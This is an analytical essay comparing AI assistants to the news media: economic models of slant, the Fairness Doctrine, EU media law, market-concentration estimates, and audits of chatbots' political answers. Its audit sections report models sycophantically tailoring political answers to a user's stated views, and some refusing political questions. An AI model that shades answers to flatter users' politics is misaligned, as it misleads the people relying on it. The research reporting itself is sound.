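A city can have a newspaper for each party, and both can still be bad. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) argue that whether competition makes each outlet more accurate depends on what readers want.

They imagine that unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent. One paper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", with a gloomy economist and a photograph of a line for unemployment benefits. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight", with a cheerful strategist. Neither prints anything false, but each leaves out what the other includes. Much of the slant in the death penalty answer in Hall's research also came from omission.

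If readers want only accuracy, newspapers don't slant their coverage, whether there is one newspaper or two. But readers may enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, even if they dislike blatant distortion. If those readers all believe the same thing, competition lowers the newspaper's price but doesn't change its slant.

If readers disagree, competition makes the slant worse. Suppose their beliefs range from −1 to 1, and they care equally about accuracy and about having their beliefs confirmed. A monopolist that wants to sell to everybody slants toward 0, the middle. Two rivals slant toward −1.5 and 1.5, which are more extreme than any reader's beliefs. If the facts are at 0, the monopolist reports 0, while the rivals report −0.75 and 0.75.

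They move that far apart to avoid competing on price. Two similar papers have to undercut each other to win the readers in between, so moving apart lets both charge more. They lose some of those readers, but up to that distance the higher price makes up for the loss.

Free assistants don't compete on price. In the model, outlets that don't compete on price try only to gain more readers, which pulls them toward the middle. So the most alarming result may not apply to free assistants, although it could apply to paid ones. The result for readers who all agree doesn't depend on price. If an assistant's users shared a prejudice, the company behind it would have a reason to flatter that prejudice, however many competitors it had.

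Mullainathan and Shleifer do find that competition benefits one kind of reader, a "conscientious reader" who buys both papers. Each paper slants by omission, and they omit opposite things, so this reader gets all the facts. This is the best theoretical argument for external pluralism, but it depends on people reading both papers. By the 1924 estimates, 22 percent of households lived in a city with papers from both parties, and 2.9 percent of all households read both, or about 13 percent of those who easily could have.

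Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro offered a more hopeful model in 2006. In it, readers want accurate news but can't check it, so they judge an outlet partly by whether its reports sound right to them. An outlet may then slant its reports toward what readers already believe just to look competent.

Here is a small version with invented numbers. Readers are 80 percent sure that a new voter ID law kept few eligible people from voting. Half of all outlets are excellent and always discover the truth, and the rest are ordinary and get it right 90 percent of the time. An ordinary outlet finds evidence that the law kept many eligible people from voting. Readers who trust it to report honestly will put the chance that it is excellent at 43 percent if it prints this, and at 52 percent if it prints what they expected. So if the truth never comes out, the outlet will have a better reputation if it lies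 about what it found.

Now suppose that the truth always becomes known. One wrong report proves that the outlet isn't excellent, and a correct one raises its reputation to 53 percent. The evidence is right 69 percent of the time, so honesty gives an average reputation of 36 percent and lying gives 16 percent. With these numbers, honesty gives the better average reputation once the chance of exposure passes about 30 percent. If each rival has an independent 15 percent chance of exposing a false report, two rivals aren't quite enough to keep the outlet honest, but three are.

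That is an argument for having several assistants, but only on factual questions, such as how many voters the law turned away. Rivals also can't embarrass an outlet in front of people who never hear from them. *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) describes the old idea that beliefs converge on the truth when people hear more points of view as "several steps removed" from competition among actual media firms.

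### The price of silence

Governments can also corrupt the news, and the number of outlets matters when they try. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models a government that has done something bad and wants the media to keep quiet about it until after the election.

Suppose the story is worth 20 in extra audience revenue, split among whichever outlets run it, and re-election is worth 110 to the government. An outlet that runs the story while the others keep quiet earns the full 20, so the government has to pay each outlet 20 for its silence, even though each would earn only 4 if all five ran the story. Silencing five outlets therefore costs 100, which the government will pay, but silencing six would cost 120, more than re-election is worth, so it won't try.

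Anything that makes the payments harder has the same effect. If laws and courts force the government to spend 2 for every 1 an outlet receives, it can afford to silence only two outlets. Besley and Prat expect outlets with widely spread ownership to be the hardest to influence, and outlets whose owners have other businesses to be easier, since a government can reward those businesses instead. Many AI companies also sell to governments or depend on their permits, so governments can reward them in the same way.

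Besley and Prat compared 88 countries. Where the top five newspapers had more than 75 percent of the market, the head of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average, against 5.3 years elsewhere, and corruption was also higher. They call this evidence crude and don't treat it as causal. Long-serving leaders may well be the reason the press is concentrated. They also describe Peru, where Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of intelligence under President Alberto Fujimori, kept careful records of his bribes. He paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians.

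Kennedy and Prat (2019) say that media concentration lets a big outlet sway more voters and makes the industry easier for politicians to capture.

This seems to contradict the contest model, in which splitting one provider into ten left total effort unchanged, but the two cases involve different political goals. An attempt to hide a scandal fails if a single outlet reports it, while a camp that wins nine assistants out of ten still changes the default for about nine tenths of users. Many independent assistants therefore offer good protection against a government that wants to hide a fact, but much less against one that wants most answers on immigration to sound friendlier to its side.

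Counting outlets can also overstate how hard it is for a government to silence the press. In Besley and Prat's model, when outlets can choose how much to spend on reporting, a few become good at it and the rest do little. The government then needs to bribe only the good ones. Likewise, twenty AI assistants would offer little more protection than three if only three of them could uncover a scandal.

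### The Fairness Doctrine

The United States tried internal pluralism in broadcasting for almost forty years. In 1949 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, adopted the Fairness Doctrine. It required stations to cover "vitally important controversial issues" and to provide a reasonable opportunity for "contrasting viewpoints" (quoted in Hazlett, 1989, *The Fairness Doctrine and the First Amendment*).

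The case that tested the rule grew out of the 1964 presidential campaign, when the journalist Fred Cook published a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate. The preacher Billy James Hargis attacked Cook on a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, and Cook demanded free time to reply. The Supreme Court unanimously took Cook's side in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). It reasoned that there weren't enough frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so the government could require the people who got one to share it.

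It later emerged that the Democratic National Committee had bought copies of Cook's book in bulk, and that Democrats had been organizing fairness complaints to make right-wing programs too expensive to air. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University examines two abuses of the doctrine, which it describes as bipartisan, alongside older fights over the airwaves. These include the Roosevelt administration's attempt to keep newspapers that opposed the New Deal out of radio. So politicians fought over channels when channels were scarce, and a rule requiring balance gave them a new way to do it.

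In practice, stations could also satisfy the rule by avoiding controversy. Hazlett and Sosa (1997) explain in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* that a station that aired one controversial opinion might have to give opponents of that opinion free airtime, which discouraged controversial speech. The rule's first duty, to cover important issues, was supposed to keep stations from avoiding them, but the FCC rarely enforced it.

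By the mid-1980s the FCC itself was asking whether the fairness doctrine was still constitutional and whether it discouraged the speech it was meant to encourage. In 1987 Congress passed a bill to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed it. The FCC abandoned the rule that August. Dennis Patrick, its chairman, told Poynter (2025) that an aide had warned him at the door of the meeting room, "You are going to have hell to pay". According to another Poynter article, the commission reasoned that cable television had brought the public many viewpoints it hadn't had before.

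Both parties then changed their minds about which side the rule helped. In 1987 some prominent conservatives, including the activist Phyllis Schlafly, wanted to keep it because they thought it helped them get a hearing on networks they considered liberal. After Rush Limbaugh and other conservative hosts became common on the radio, it was mostly Democrats who talked of bringing the rule back and Republicans who called that censorship. People who fight over an assistant's default may also be wrong about which side it will favor in ten years.

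The country had two all-talk radio stations in 1960 and 1,130 in 1995. Hazlett and Sosa found that news and talk programming grew sharply after the repeal, and they read this as evidence that the doctrine had been suppressing it. That is plausible, but other changes may also have contributed. AM stations were losing their music listeners to FM and needed something else to broadcast, and Limbaugh's show went national in 1988.

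Amarasinghe and Raschky (2024) studied how one of the new programs, Limbaugh's show, affected listeners. They mapped the signal of every US station that carried it to estimate each county's exposure, then compared exposure with county results in presidential elections from 1980 to 2020 and with surveys of individuals. They conclude that the show fitted listeners' existing beliefs into a single conservative story, intensified them and increased polarization, but didn't change people's policy preferences. The study measures the effect of one very successful program, not of the repeal, but it's the best available evidence on the kind of broadcasting that the repeal allowed.

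Opponents no longer had to fight over who was owed fifteen minutes on a station in Pennsylvania, which is roughly what we would expect from the fourth link in the argument about concentration. But American politics didn't get calmer. Someone who wants many partisan assistants in order to end the fight over defaults has reason to expect that fight to end, but not to count on calmer politics overall.

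### European law and "opinion power"

European governments worry more openly about who shapes public opinion. German law calls this influence *Meinungsmacht*, or opinion power, and forbids any private company from gaining a dominant share of it through television. The law presumes a company is dominant once it reaches 30 percent of viewing.

Applying this idea across different media has proved difficult. In 2006 Germany's media concentration commission blocked the publisher Axel Springer from buying the television group ProSiebenSat.1. The group had only about 22 percent of viewers, but the commission converted Springer's newspapers and magazines into an equivalent television audience and arrived at a combined share of 42 percent. The courts eventually ruled the refusal unlawful. Anyone who wanted to include a chatbot in such a calculation would have to decide how much television viewing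 is equivalent to an answer about a political topic such as immigration.

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires every EU country to assess how media mergers affect pluralism, separately from the usual competition review. Authorities must consider how a merger would affect the formation of public opinion and the diversity of the media available, including online, as well as the safeguards for editorial independence and whether the companies could survive without merging. The test covers mergers that involve a media company or an online platform that gives access to media content. It might therefore apply to an AI company that bought a newspaper group, but it wouldn't apply to an assistant that reached half the population through its own popularity.

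Another part of the act, which applies from May 2027, gives people the right to change the default settings of any device or interface that controls access to radio and television programs. Lawmakers had smart TVs in mind, where the manufacturer decides which services appear first. The right covers what people can find, not the content of programs. An equivalent for assistants would have to go further and let users change the tone or viewpoint of the answers, much as proposals for social media "middleware" would let people choose who filters their feeds.

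Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, extended the idea of opinion power to social media platforms in 2020. She argued that platforms have political power of their own through the systems that decide what people see. She also argued that governments strengthen this power when they ask platforms to police misinformation. She would rather governments disperse the power than write rules for how platforms use it.

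The argument applies readily to assistants. A law requiring every assistant to be balanced would leave a few companies to decide what balance means for everyone and give their decisions official backing. External pluralists would instead favor what Fisher and colleagues call "neutrality through diversity".

Apart from Stray and colleagues' preference for a single trusted source, there are two good objections to dispersing power. It does nothing about models that all learned from similar text. It's also unclear how much power there is to disperse, because reach isn't the same as influence. The newspapers of 1924 had plenty of readers, but Gentzkow and colleagues found no effect of their partisanship on votes.

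### How far the comparison carries

American courts probably wouldn't accept a Fairness Doctrine for assistants. In 1974, five years after *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had attacked. The law's defenders pointed out that many cities had only one newspaper by then, but the Court didn't accept this as grounds for regulation, though it had accepted the shortage of broadcast frequencies. Assistants are scarce for much the same reason as newspapers. Nobody needs a license to start one, but training a leading model is very expensive.

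A station that gave the other side thirty minutes lost airtime it could have sold, whereas adding a second paragraph to an assistant's answer costs a company almost nothing. One answer can also give people who would never buy a second newspaper the comparison that a conscientious reader gets from reading both. And people may be less eager for confirmation than Mullainathan and Shleifer's readers, since balanced answers lost little approval in Stray and colleagues' survey. These are strong reasons to think that internal pluralism suits assistants better than it suited radio. But a company that fears complaints about balance will still be tempted to have its assistant decline political questions altogether, just as stations avoided controversy.

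The comparison with newspapers is weakest when an assistant tailors its answers to each user. A newspaper had to print one slant for all its readers, which left room for a rival with the opposite slant. An assistant that guesses a user's politics can give Republicans a Republican answer and Democrats a Democratic one. Like Steiner's monopolist with a channel for every viewer, it would leave no neglected audience for a competitor to serve. Its answers would look diverse across the whole population, though each user might see only one side.

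Being able to try another assistant in a minute, often for free, should make it easier for users to compare answers and harder for one company to keep unhappy users. But few households in 1924 took newspapers from both parties, even though a second paper cost only about five dollars a year.

Assistants also answer in private. The complaint that led to the end of the Fairness Doctrine came from a peace group in Syracuse, New York, that had seen a local station's advertisements for a nuclear power plant and wanted the other side on the air. Anyone with a television could have checked the group's claim. Outsiders can't see what an assistant tells a million people about nuclear power, and if it tailors its answers, a critic who asks the same question may get a different one. Rivals and regulators would find it harder to catch a slanted assistant than a slanted newspaper, and its users may have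 nothing to compare its answers with.

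## How concentrated the use of AI assistants is

OpenAI says that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's compilation of traffic data, found no current figure for Claude. User counts like these can't be converted into market shares, so the evidence that a few assistants account for most use comes from outside estimates. Those estimates put ChatGPT's share at anything from under 40 to over 80 percent, depending on what is counted.

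### What each measure counts

| What is counted | Where and when | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits | US, October 2026 | 62.9% | 16.5% | 14.8% |
| Web visits | World, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Monthly users, web and app | World, May 2026 | 46% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Daily app users | US, April 2026 | 38.1% | about 25% | 13.1% |
| Web and app sessions | World, September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% |
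| Adults who ever use it | US, February 2026 | 44% | 24% | 6% |

The web figures come from the analytics firm Similarweb. It tracks the browsing of a panel of millions of people and adds data that some websites share, according to *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by the OECD.AI team. Momentic reports Similarweb's estimates for seven large assistants that have their own websites. These estimates exclude all use of the assistants' phone apps, as well as Meta AI, which people mostly reach through Meta's other apps.

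Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, a study by a search-marketing agency, estimated that 83 percent of chatbot use worldwide takes place in mobile apps, which web traffic figures leave out. When Graphite added app sessions to web visits for six assistants, ChatGPT had 61 billion of the 76 billion sessions in September 2026, as EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports. But a web visit ends only after half an hour of inactivity, while app sessions have no such rule, so someone who checks an app five times in 30 minutes could be counted five times. Graphite also had no way to check the app data, and its chief executive discloses a financial interest in arguing that AI use is large.

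Counting users instead of sessions makes ChatGPT look much less dominant. ChatGPT's share of users across app and web fell below half for the first time in March 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). The American Bazaar reports that by the end of May, ChatGPT had over 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. Those numbers match the published shares only if the total is about 2.4 billion, which suggests that someone who uses two assistants is counted twice.

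ChatGPT can have a 46 percent share even if most chatbot users use it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. About half used chatbots and 44 percent used ChatGPT, so close to nine in ten chatbot users used ChatGPT.

User counts also count someone who opened an assistant once the same as someone who uses it all day. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) puts monthly time per user at about 215 minutes for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. ChatGPT has about 55 percent of the three assistants' combined users in Sensor Tower's data. If Huang's averages apply to all of those users, ChatGPT has about 71 percent of the total time spent on the three assistants.

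The figures for daily app users are the hardest to trust. They come from Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief that left Meta AI out of its US shares until the summer. Shares from before and after that change aren't comparable, because Meta AI had 17.7 percent in August, just ahead of Gemini. The totals also look too small. The August brief, *GenAI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), gives Meta AI 2 million daily US users and 18 percent of the market, which implies about 11 million daily users for all the apps together. In the Pew survey, about a quarter of adults, or more than 60 million people, used a chatbot every day. Web use seems unlikely to explain all of that gap.

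Surveys pick up assistants that traffic data misses, but they depend on people remembering and recognizing what they used. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* found that 17 percent of adults reported using Microsoft's Copilot, 14 percent Meta AI and 8 percent Grok. Copilot had only 1.1 percent of US web visits in October, because most people use it inside Windows, Edge or Microsoft's office software. Only 6 percent of adults reported using Claude in February, but it had 14.8 percent of web visits in October. It grew quickly between those months, and its users may also be unusually heavy ones.

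### Working out the index

Economists often summarize market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. You square each company's percentage share and add up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to 0. For US web visits in October 2026, in the order ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Copilot, Perplexity and DeepSeek, the sum is

62.9² + 16.5² + 14.8² + 2.6² + 1.1² + 1.1² + 1.0² ≈ 4,460

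ChatGPT's share alone contributes 3,956 of that.

The 2023 US merger guidelines define a market as "highly concentrated" if its score is above 1,800. Linklaters' *Out Over Their Skis?*, which discusses the draft guidelines, gives the previous threshold as 2,500. Since n companies of equal size score 10,000/n, a score of 1,800 is equivalent to between five and six equal companies, and 4,460 to about 2.2.

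Sensor Tower's worldwide user shares give a lower score. The top three assistants contribute 46² + 27.7² + 10.3², or about 2,990. Every other assistant had less than 5 percent, so the remaining 16 percent can add at most 76, for a total between 2,990 and 3,070. That is equivalent to a market with a little over three equal companies. On Graphite's count of sessions, ChatGPT's 81 percent alone contributes 6,561, equivalent to about one and a half equal companies.

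All of these scores are far above the line, and counting the assistants missing from the data probably wouldn't change that. Even if the uncounted use were spread over many tiny assistants, it would have to make up 36 percent of the whole market to bring the US web score down to 1,800.

The guidelines help officials judge whether a merger would harm competition. A high score doesn't make a company's position unlawful, and it doesn't measure political influence. But a market that resembles one and a half to three equal companies is far below the 13 at which the camps in the contest model stopped fighting. Each of these market shares also puts ChatGPT above Germany's 30 percent threshold for television companies.

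For a fight over voter ID, the US figures matter more than the worldwide ones, and use on the web is more concentrated in the US than worldwide, where the HHI was about 3,970 in October. Assistants' shares vary a good deal in other countries. In September, ChatGPT had 68 percent of visits to the seven assistants in the United Kingdom, while Gemini was slightly ahead of ChatGPT in Italy. In China, DeepSeek had 73 percent of visits to these seven, but Chinese assistants outside the group, such as Doubao, are larger there.

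### The fall since early 2025

Momentic's compilation covers the same seven assistants back to February 2025, so it can show a trend. The last column gives the HHI, calculated from all seven shares.

| Month | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 76.5% | 5.6% | 1.4% | 6,040 |
| May 2025 | 79.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 6,350 |
| October 2025 | 73.1% | 14.0% | 2.3% | 5,580 |
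| January 2026 | 64.5% | 23.3% | 2.3% | 4,740 |
| April 2026 | 54.7% | 27.4% | 8.2% | 3,840 |
| July 2026 | 55.3% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 3,920 |
| October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 3,970 |

Between May 2025 and April 2026 the index fell by about 40 percent, a very fast change for a market this size. Then it stopped falling. Claude kept gaining share after April, but Gemini lost some and ChatGPT recovered a little.

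Gemini's growth accounted for most of the fall. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* attributes that growth to the distribution Google already had through Search, Android and its office software. Claude's visits more than doubled in March 2026, during a boycott of ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's web visits stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion a month from July 2025 to October 2026, while the rest of the market grew. In Pew's surveys, the share of US adults using ChatGPT rose from 34 to 44 percent in a year. Its market share fell even as more people used it, which complicates any test of whether concentration drives political conflict. The fight over ChatGPT's defaults should have eased between mid-2025 and spring 2026 if it depends on market share, but the stakes rose over that period if it depends on how many people get those defaults.

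### Why counting companies can mislead

A list of seven assistants overstates the market's variety if several of them run on the same model. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models. If all of Copilot's answers still came from those models, it would make sense to count Copilot and ChatGPT as one provider, which would raise the US web score by 2 × 62.9 × 1.1, or about 140 points. The increase is small only because few people use Copilot on the web, and it would be larger in a measure that included office software.

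Most products built on someone else's model don't appear in these figures. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that about 45 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from its programming interface, through which other companies' software uses Claude. A customer-service bot or legal research tool that runs on Claude adds nothing to Claude's visit count. The use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is even harder to count. When a company runs one on its own servers, that use doesn't appear in Similarweb's data, and the model's developer may not know about it either.

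Counting companies can also make the market look more uniform than it is, because operators can change a model's defaults and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it.

The largest gap is probably search. Google puts an AI summary at the top of many results pages, where people read it without choosing to use an assistant. Six in ten US adults told Pew they read AI search summaries, compared with the 44 percent who use ChatGPT. Similarweb found Google's summaries on more than 43 percent of US searches.

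If Google's search summaries count as AI assistants, the US market has two very large providers, and Google may be the larger one. By Graphite's estimates, Americans made nearly three visits to search engines for every chatbot session in late 2025, and about 87 percent of those visits were to Google. If a summary appeared on 43 percent of those Google visits, Americans got about 110 Google summaries for every 100 sessions with all the chatbots combined. This calculation is rough, because the dates of the figures don't quite match and one visit can include several searches. The rate at which summaries appear on political searches could also be quite different.

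Readers also have less control over a summary than over a chatbot's answer. A ChatGPT user who dislikes its tone can ask for a different one, but someone who searches for "voter ID laws" gets Google's default, usually before considering whether to ask an AI.

Having several assistants to choose from matters less if people stick to one. Apptopia's July brief found that 86 percent of US chatbot-app users opened only one app at least five times in a month in the second quarter of 2026. The other 14 percent are the nearest thing to Mullainathan and Shleifer's conscientious readers, and they are about as rare as households that read both parties' papers were in the two-party newspaper cities of 1924. But 14 percent overstates how many users consult two assistants about politics, since many of them presumably keep the second app for coding or pictures.

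### Use for news and politics

The political defaults of AI assistants matter mainly when people use them for news or information, rather than for tasks like writing emails and debugging code. In the Pew survey, 13 percent of US adults, or about a quarter of chatbot users, said they get news from chatbots. Roughly four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information.

Conversation records give a lower figure. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data Anthropic released on conversations in April and May 2026. Politics and public records was the main topic of about half a percent of US conversations, ranking 66th of 189 topics, tied with home furnishing. Nearly half of these political conversations ended in an explanation, and more than a fifth in an analysis or summary. Only 3 percent ended in advice or a recommendation, so voters like Mia Taylor,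 who asked Claude for help with her ballot, were unusual.

In the eight states with enough data that held congressional primaries in May, the political share of conversations rose from about 0.4 to 0.5 percent, while it barely changed in 22 states with later primaries. Comparing the two groups, Free Systems estimates that a primary raised the share by about 20 percent. Eight states is a small sample, but only two of the 210 topics tested rose more in the states that voted, and conversations about geopolitics and personal finance showed no similar rise.

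The half-percent figure may be too low. The data records only what a conversation was mainly about, so a student's essay on immigration might count as homework. Claude's users also aren't typical, because many use it for programming, which makes every other topic a smaller share of the total. But the category also includes requests about public records, which may have nothing to do with politics.

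Even if only a small share of conversations with AI assistants are political, the total can be large. The seven assistants had 1.95 billion US web visits in October. If each visit was one conversation and half a percent were political, that would be about 10 million political conversations, not counting apps or search summaries. Free Systems makes a similar point about Facebook. Facebook executives used to say that politics was only about 6 percent of what people saw in their feeds, but that didn't settle the argument over whether Facebook affected elections.

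The use of AI assistants for news may also be less concentrated than their use overall. *Which AI chatbot does each industry depend on?* (locaihost_data, 2026) used Similarweb's data to see which chatbots send visitors to 2,429 of the most popular websites. ChatGPT sent 83.5 percent of the chatbot referrals at the typical university site but only 39.6 percent at news sites, where Perplexity had a larger share than it does elsewhere. But referrals leave out anyone who asks ChatGPT what happened in Congress today and reads the answer without clicking a link, and Similarweb found that only about 7 percent of US ChatGPT prompts in May 2026 produced citations.

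## Audits: do rival assistants answer political questions differently?

Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's answer on voter ID can put the same question to Gemini, Claude or Grok. To see whether the answers differ, researchers have asked rival assistants the same political questions. Some give the assistants quizzes, some count the arguments in their written answers, and some ask people to rate those answers. These methods often give different results for the same company's models, and Grok, for example, has come out as left-leaning, right-leaning and even-handed.

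### Political quizzes

The simplest method is to give a chatbot a political questionnaire designed for people. In the Political Compass Test, people rate how much they agree with 62 statements and get a position on an economic scale and a social one. Pew's Political Typology Quiz has 16 questions and sorts people into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

In late 2025, researchers at Brookings gave both quizzes to seven chatbots, asking every question three times, each in a new chat. If a chatbot refused, they told it up to five times to pick one of the options. Most of the mainstream chatbots then picked one, and their answers leaned left. Gemini kept refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out during the study, refused far more often than its predecessor and sometimes added that it was choosing arbitrarily because the researchers insisted.

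Two of the seven chatbots were built for conservatives. Arya, from the social media platform Gab, scored far right on both quizzes, but its answers to 42.5 percent of the questions changed between repeats. It also garbled the options, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly". Truth Search, from the platform Truth Social, cited only conservative outlets but scored left of center on both quizzes. Brookings attributes this to Truth Search's reliance on Perplexity, another company's answer engine, and says Truth Social seems to have changed little except the sources.

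Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier test, but Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". So even after a company deliberately retrains a model, whether it looks conservative can depend on the quiz.

Auditors who score a model with a quiz also assume that it would give anyone the same answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this on six models using Pew survey questions for which they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' 70–77 percent of the time. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that fell to 14–43 percent, and all six models ended up right of center. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93 percent.

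Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that models treat an unexplained multiple-choice political question as coming from an academic who wants a liberal answer. When they asked the models which option the asker was hoping for, the models named the Democratic option 75 percent of the time with no introduction, not far below the 87 percent for a self-described progressive. This isn't strong evidence about the cause, because a model's account of its own behavior can be wrong. The lopsided shift isn't strong evidence either, because a model that starts at 75 percent has more room to fall than to rise. But the shift is too large to ignore, and it means a quiz score measures how a model answers quizzes from strangers, which is a small part of what people use it for.

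Quizzes may also fail to predict how a model handles a concrete decision. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare candidates. The models tended to agree most with left-wing parties. Nine leading models then read official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and were asked to vote yes or no on each. Gemini refused almost every time. Of the other eight, most were closest to centrist parties. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48, with no preference between progressive and conservative proposals.

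Barmettler compares the models to cautious civil servants. Another possible explanation is that their answers reflect vote results in the training data. The votes took place between 2021 and 2026, so many of the outcomes could have been included. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the winning side 98 percent of the time, and 92 percent of the time even when the vote was close. A model that reproduced known results would look centrist, because the parties in the middle are usually on the winning side.

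### Counting the arguments in an answer

In June 2026, Schaul tested the models for The Washington Post by letting them write short answers and then sorting the arguments into left and right. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80 percent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, and just one answer contained only right-leaning ones. For DeepSeek's model, 70 percent of answers were left-only. Gemini gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but even more of its answers, 40 percent, were left-only.

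Half of the answers from Gab's Arya gave only left-leaning arguments, a poor result by Gab's own standards. The same brand had earlier received the most right-leaning result possible on Pew's quiz. Gab may have changed the model in the months between the two tests. It's also possible that training a model to choose conservative options on a questionnaire does little to change the arguments it gives when it writes freely.

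The 30-word limit in the Post's test probably made one-sided answers more common by leaving little room for a second side, but Gemini had the same limit, so it can't be the whole explanation. A bigger problem is that someone has to decide which arguments count as left or right and which questions should have two sides. The Decoder objects that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or basic rights, in which case a one-sided answer may be correct.

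Counting a model's arguments also gives it a single score, which hides any difference in how the model treats different users. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) looked for such differences in 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In the abortion conversations, a simulated user chatted for a while, revealed conservative, liberal or undecided views, asked "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. If the system took a position, two AI judges scored it from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Describing both sides without endorsing either counted as taking no position.

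Some of the conversations began with the question, without any earlier chat, so they show each system's default behavior. GPT-5.5 almost always took a position, and its first answers averaged 6.8. The other five systems took no position at least 98 percent of the time.

The systems became much less alike once the user had revealed a view:

- GPT-5.5 averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones.
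- Gemma, Google's open-weight model, never took a position with anyone.
- Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and hardly ever with anybody else.
- Grok mostly declined, but when it did answer, it averaged about 4 with strongly liberal users and close to 0 with strongly conservative ones.

If an auditor scores every refusal as a 5, most of these systems look centrist. That scoring would also have hidden a change in Grok, whose overall average on abortion was 5.1 for the version Timoneda tested in February 2026 and 4.7 for the one tested in July. When the February version took a position with strongly liberal users, it averaged 9.2. The July version had stopped agreeing with those users but still agreed with conservatives.

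On climate change, most of the systems gave believers and skeptics the same scientific consensus. Grok was again the exception, scoring 9.6 when the user had revealed nothing and 6.8 with strong skeptics, on a scale where 10 is the consensus. Every system tended to agree with the user about pineapple on pizza, so the restraint on abortion isn't a general reluctance to take sides.

Claude's abortion scores rest on only 65 answers. The two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude, were also among the systems tested, though the main results hold with either judge alone. Timoneda reached Claude, GPT and Grok through programming interfaces, which leaves out instructions such as those Anthropic adds on Claude.ai. Despite these limitations, the results are the best evidence so far that assistants already tailor political answers to the user.

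### Asking people what they see

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). On 18 of the questions, people rated nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw one in the models from seven of the eight companies.

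People rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's. xAI's models came second, despite Musk's promises of neutrality. On average, the ratings for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Grok was the most left-slanted in a later round, which covered models released by late summer 2025.

Democrats' agreement is the most persuasive part of this, because if only Republicans had seen a left slant, we could attribute it to partisans disliking answers that don't flatter them. But ratings measure perception, and Hall concedes that people may see a slant in a factually correct answer, or no slant in an incorrect one. Readers may also miss an omission, because someone who has never heard the best argument for voter ID laws won't notice that it's absent. Surveys of this size are too expensive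 to repeat for every new model.

DeepSeek's ratings show how little one audit can settle. People rated its 2025 models as about neutral, while the Post's 2026 test found that 70 percent of its answers gave only left-leaning arguments. Both the model and the method had changed, so it is unclear which explains the difference.

### When companies grade themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an evaluation of political bias in late 2025. Both used AI models as graders, which makes the tests easier to repeat on each new release.

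OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from angry liberal to angry conservative. Its GPT-5 model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on the five kinds of bias OpenAI had defined. The older GPT-4o and o3 scored at worst 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Bias appeared mainly after emotionally charged prompts and was strongest after charged liberal ones.

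That last finding seems to contradict Törnberg and Schimmel, who found that models moved much further for conservatives. The two results may be compatible, because they are measured from different baselines. In Timoneda's conversations, GPT-5.5 moved 2.0 points from its default for strong conservatives and 1.6 for strong liberals. But its answers to the liberals were 3.4 points from the midpoint of the scale, and its answers to the conservatives were only 0.2 points from it. A model whose default leans left can end up close to neutral when it shifts toward a conservative user's views.

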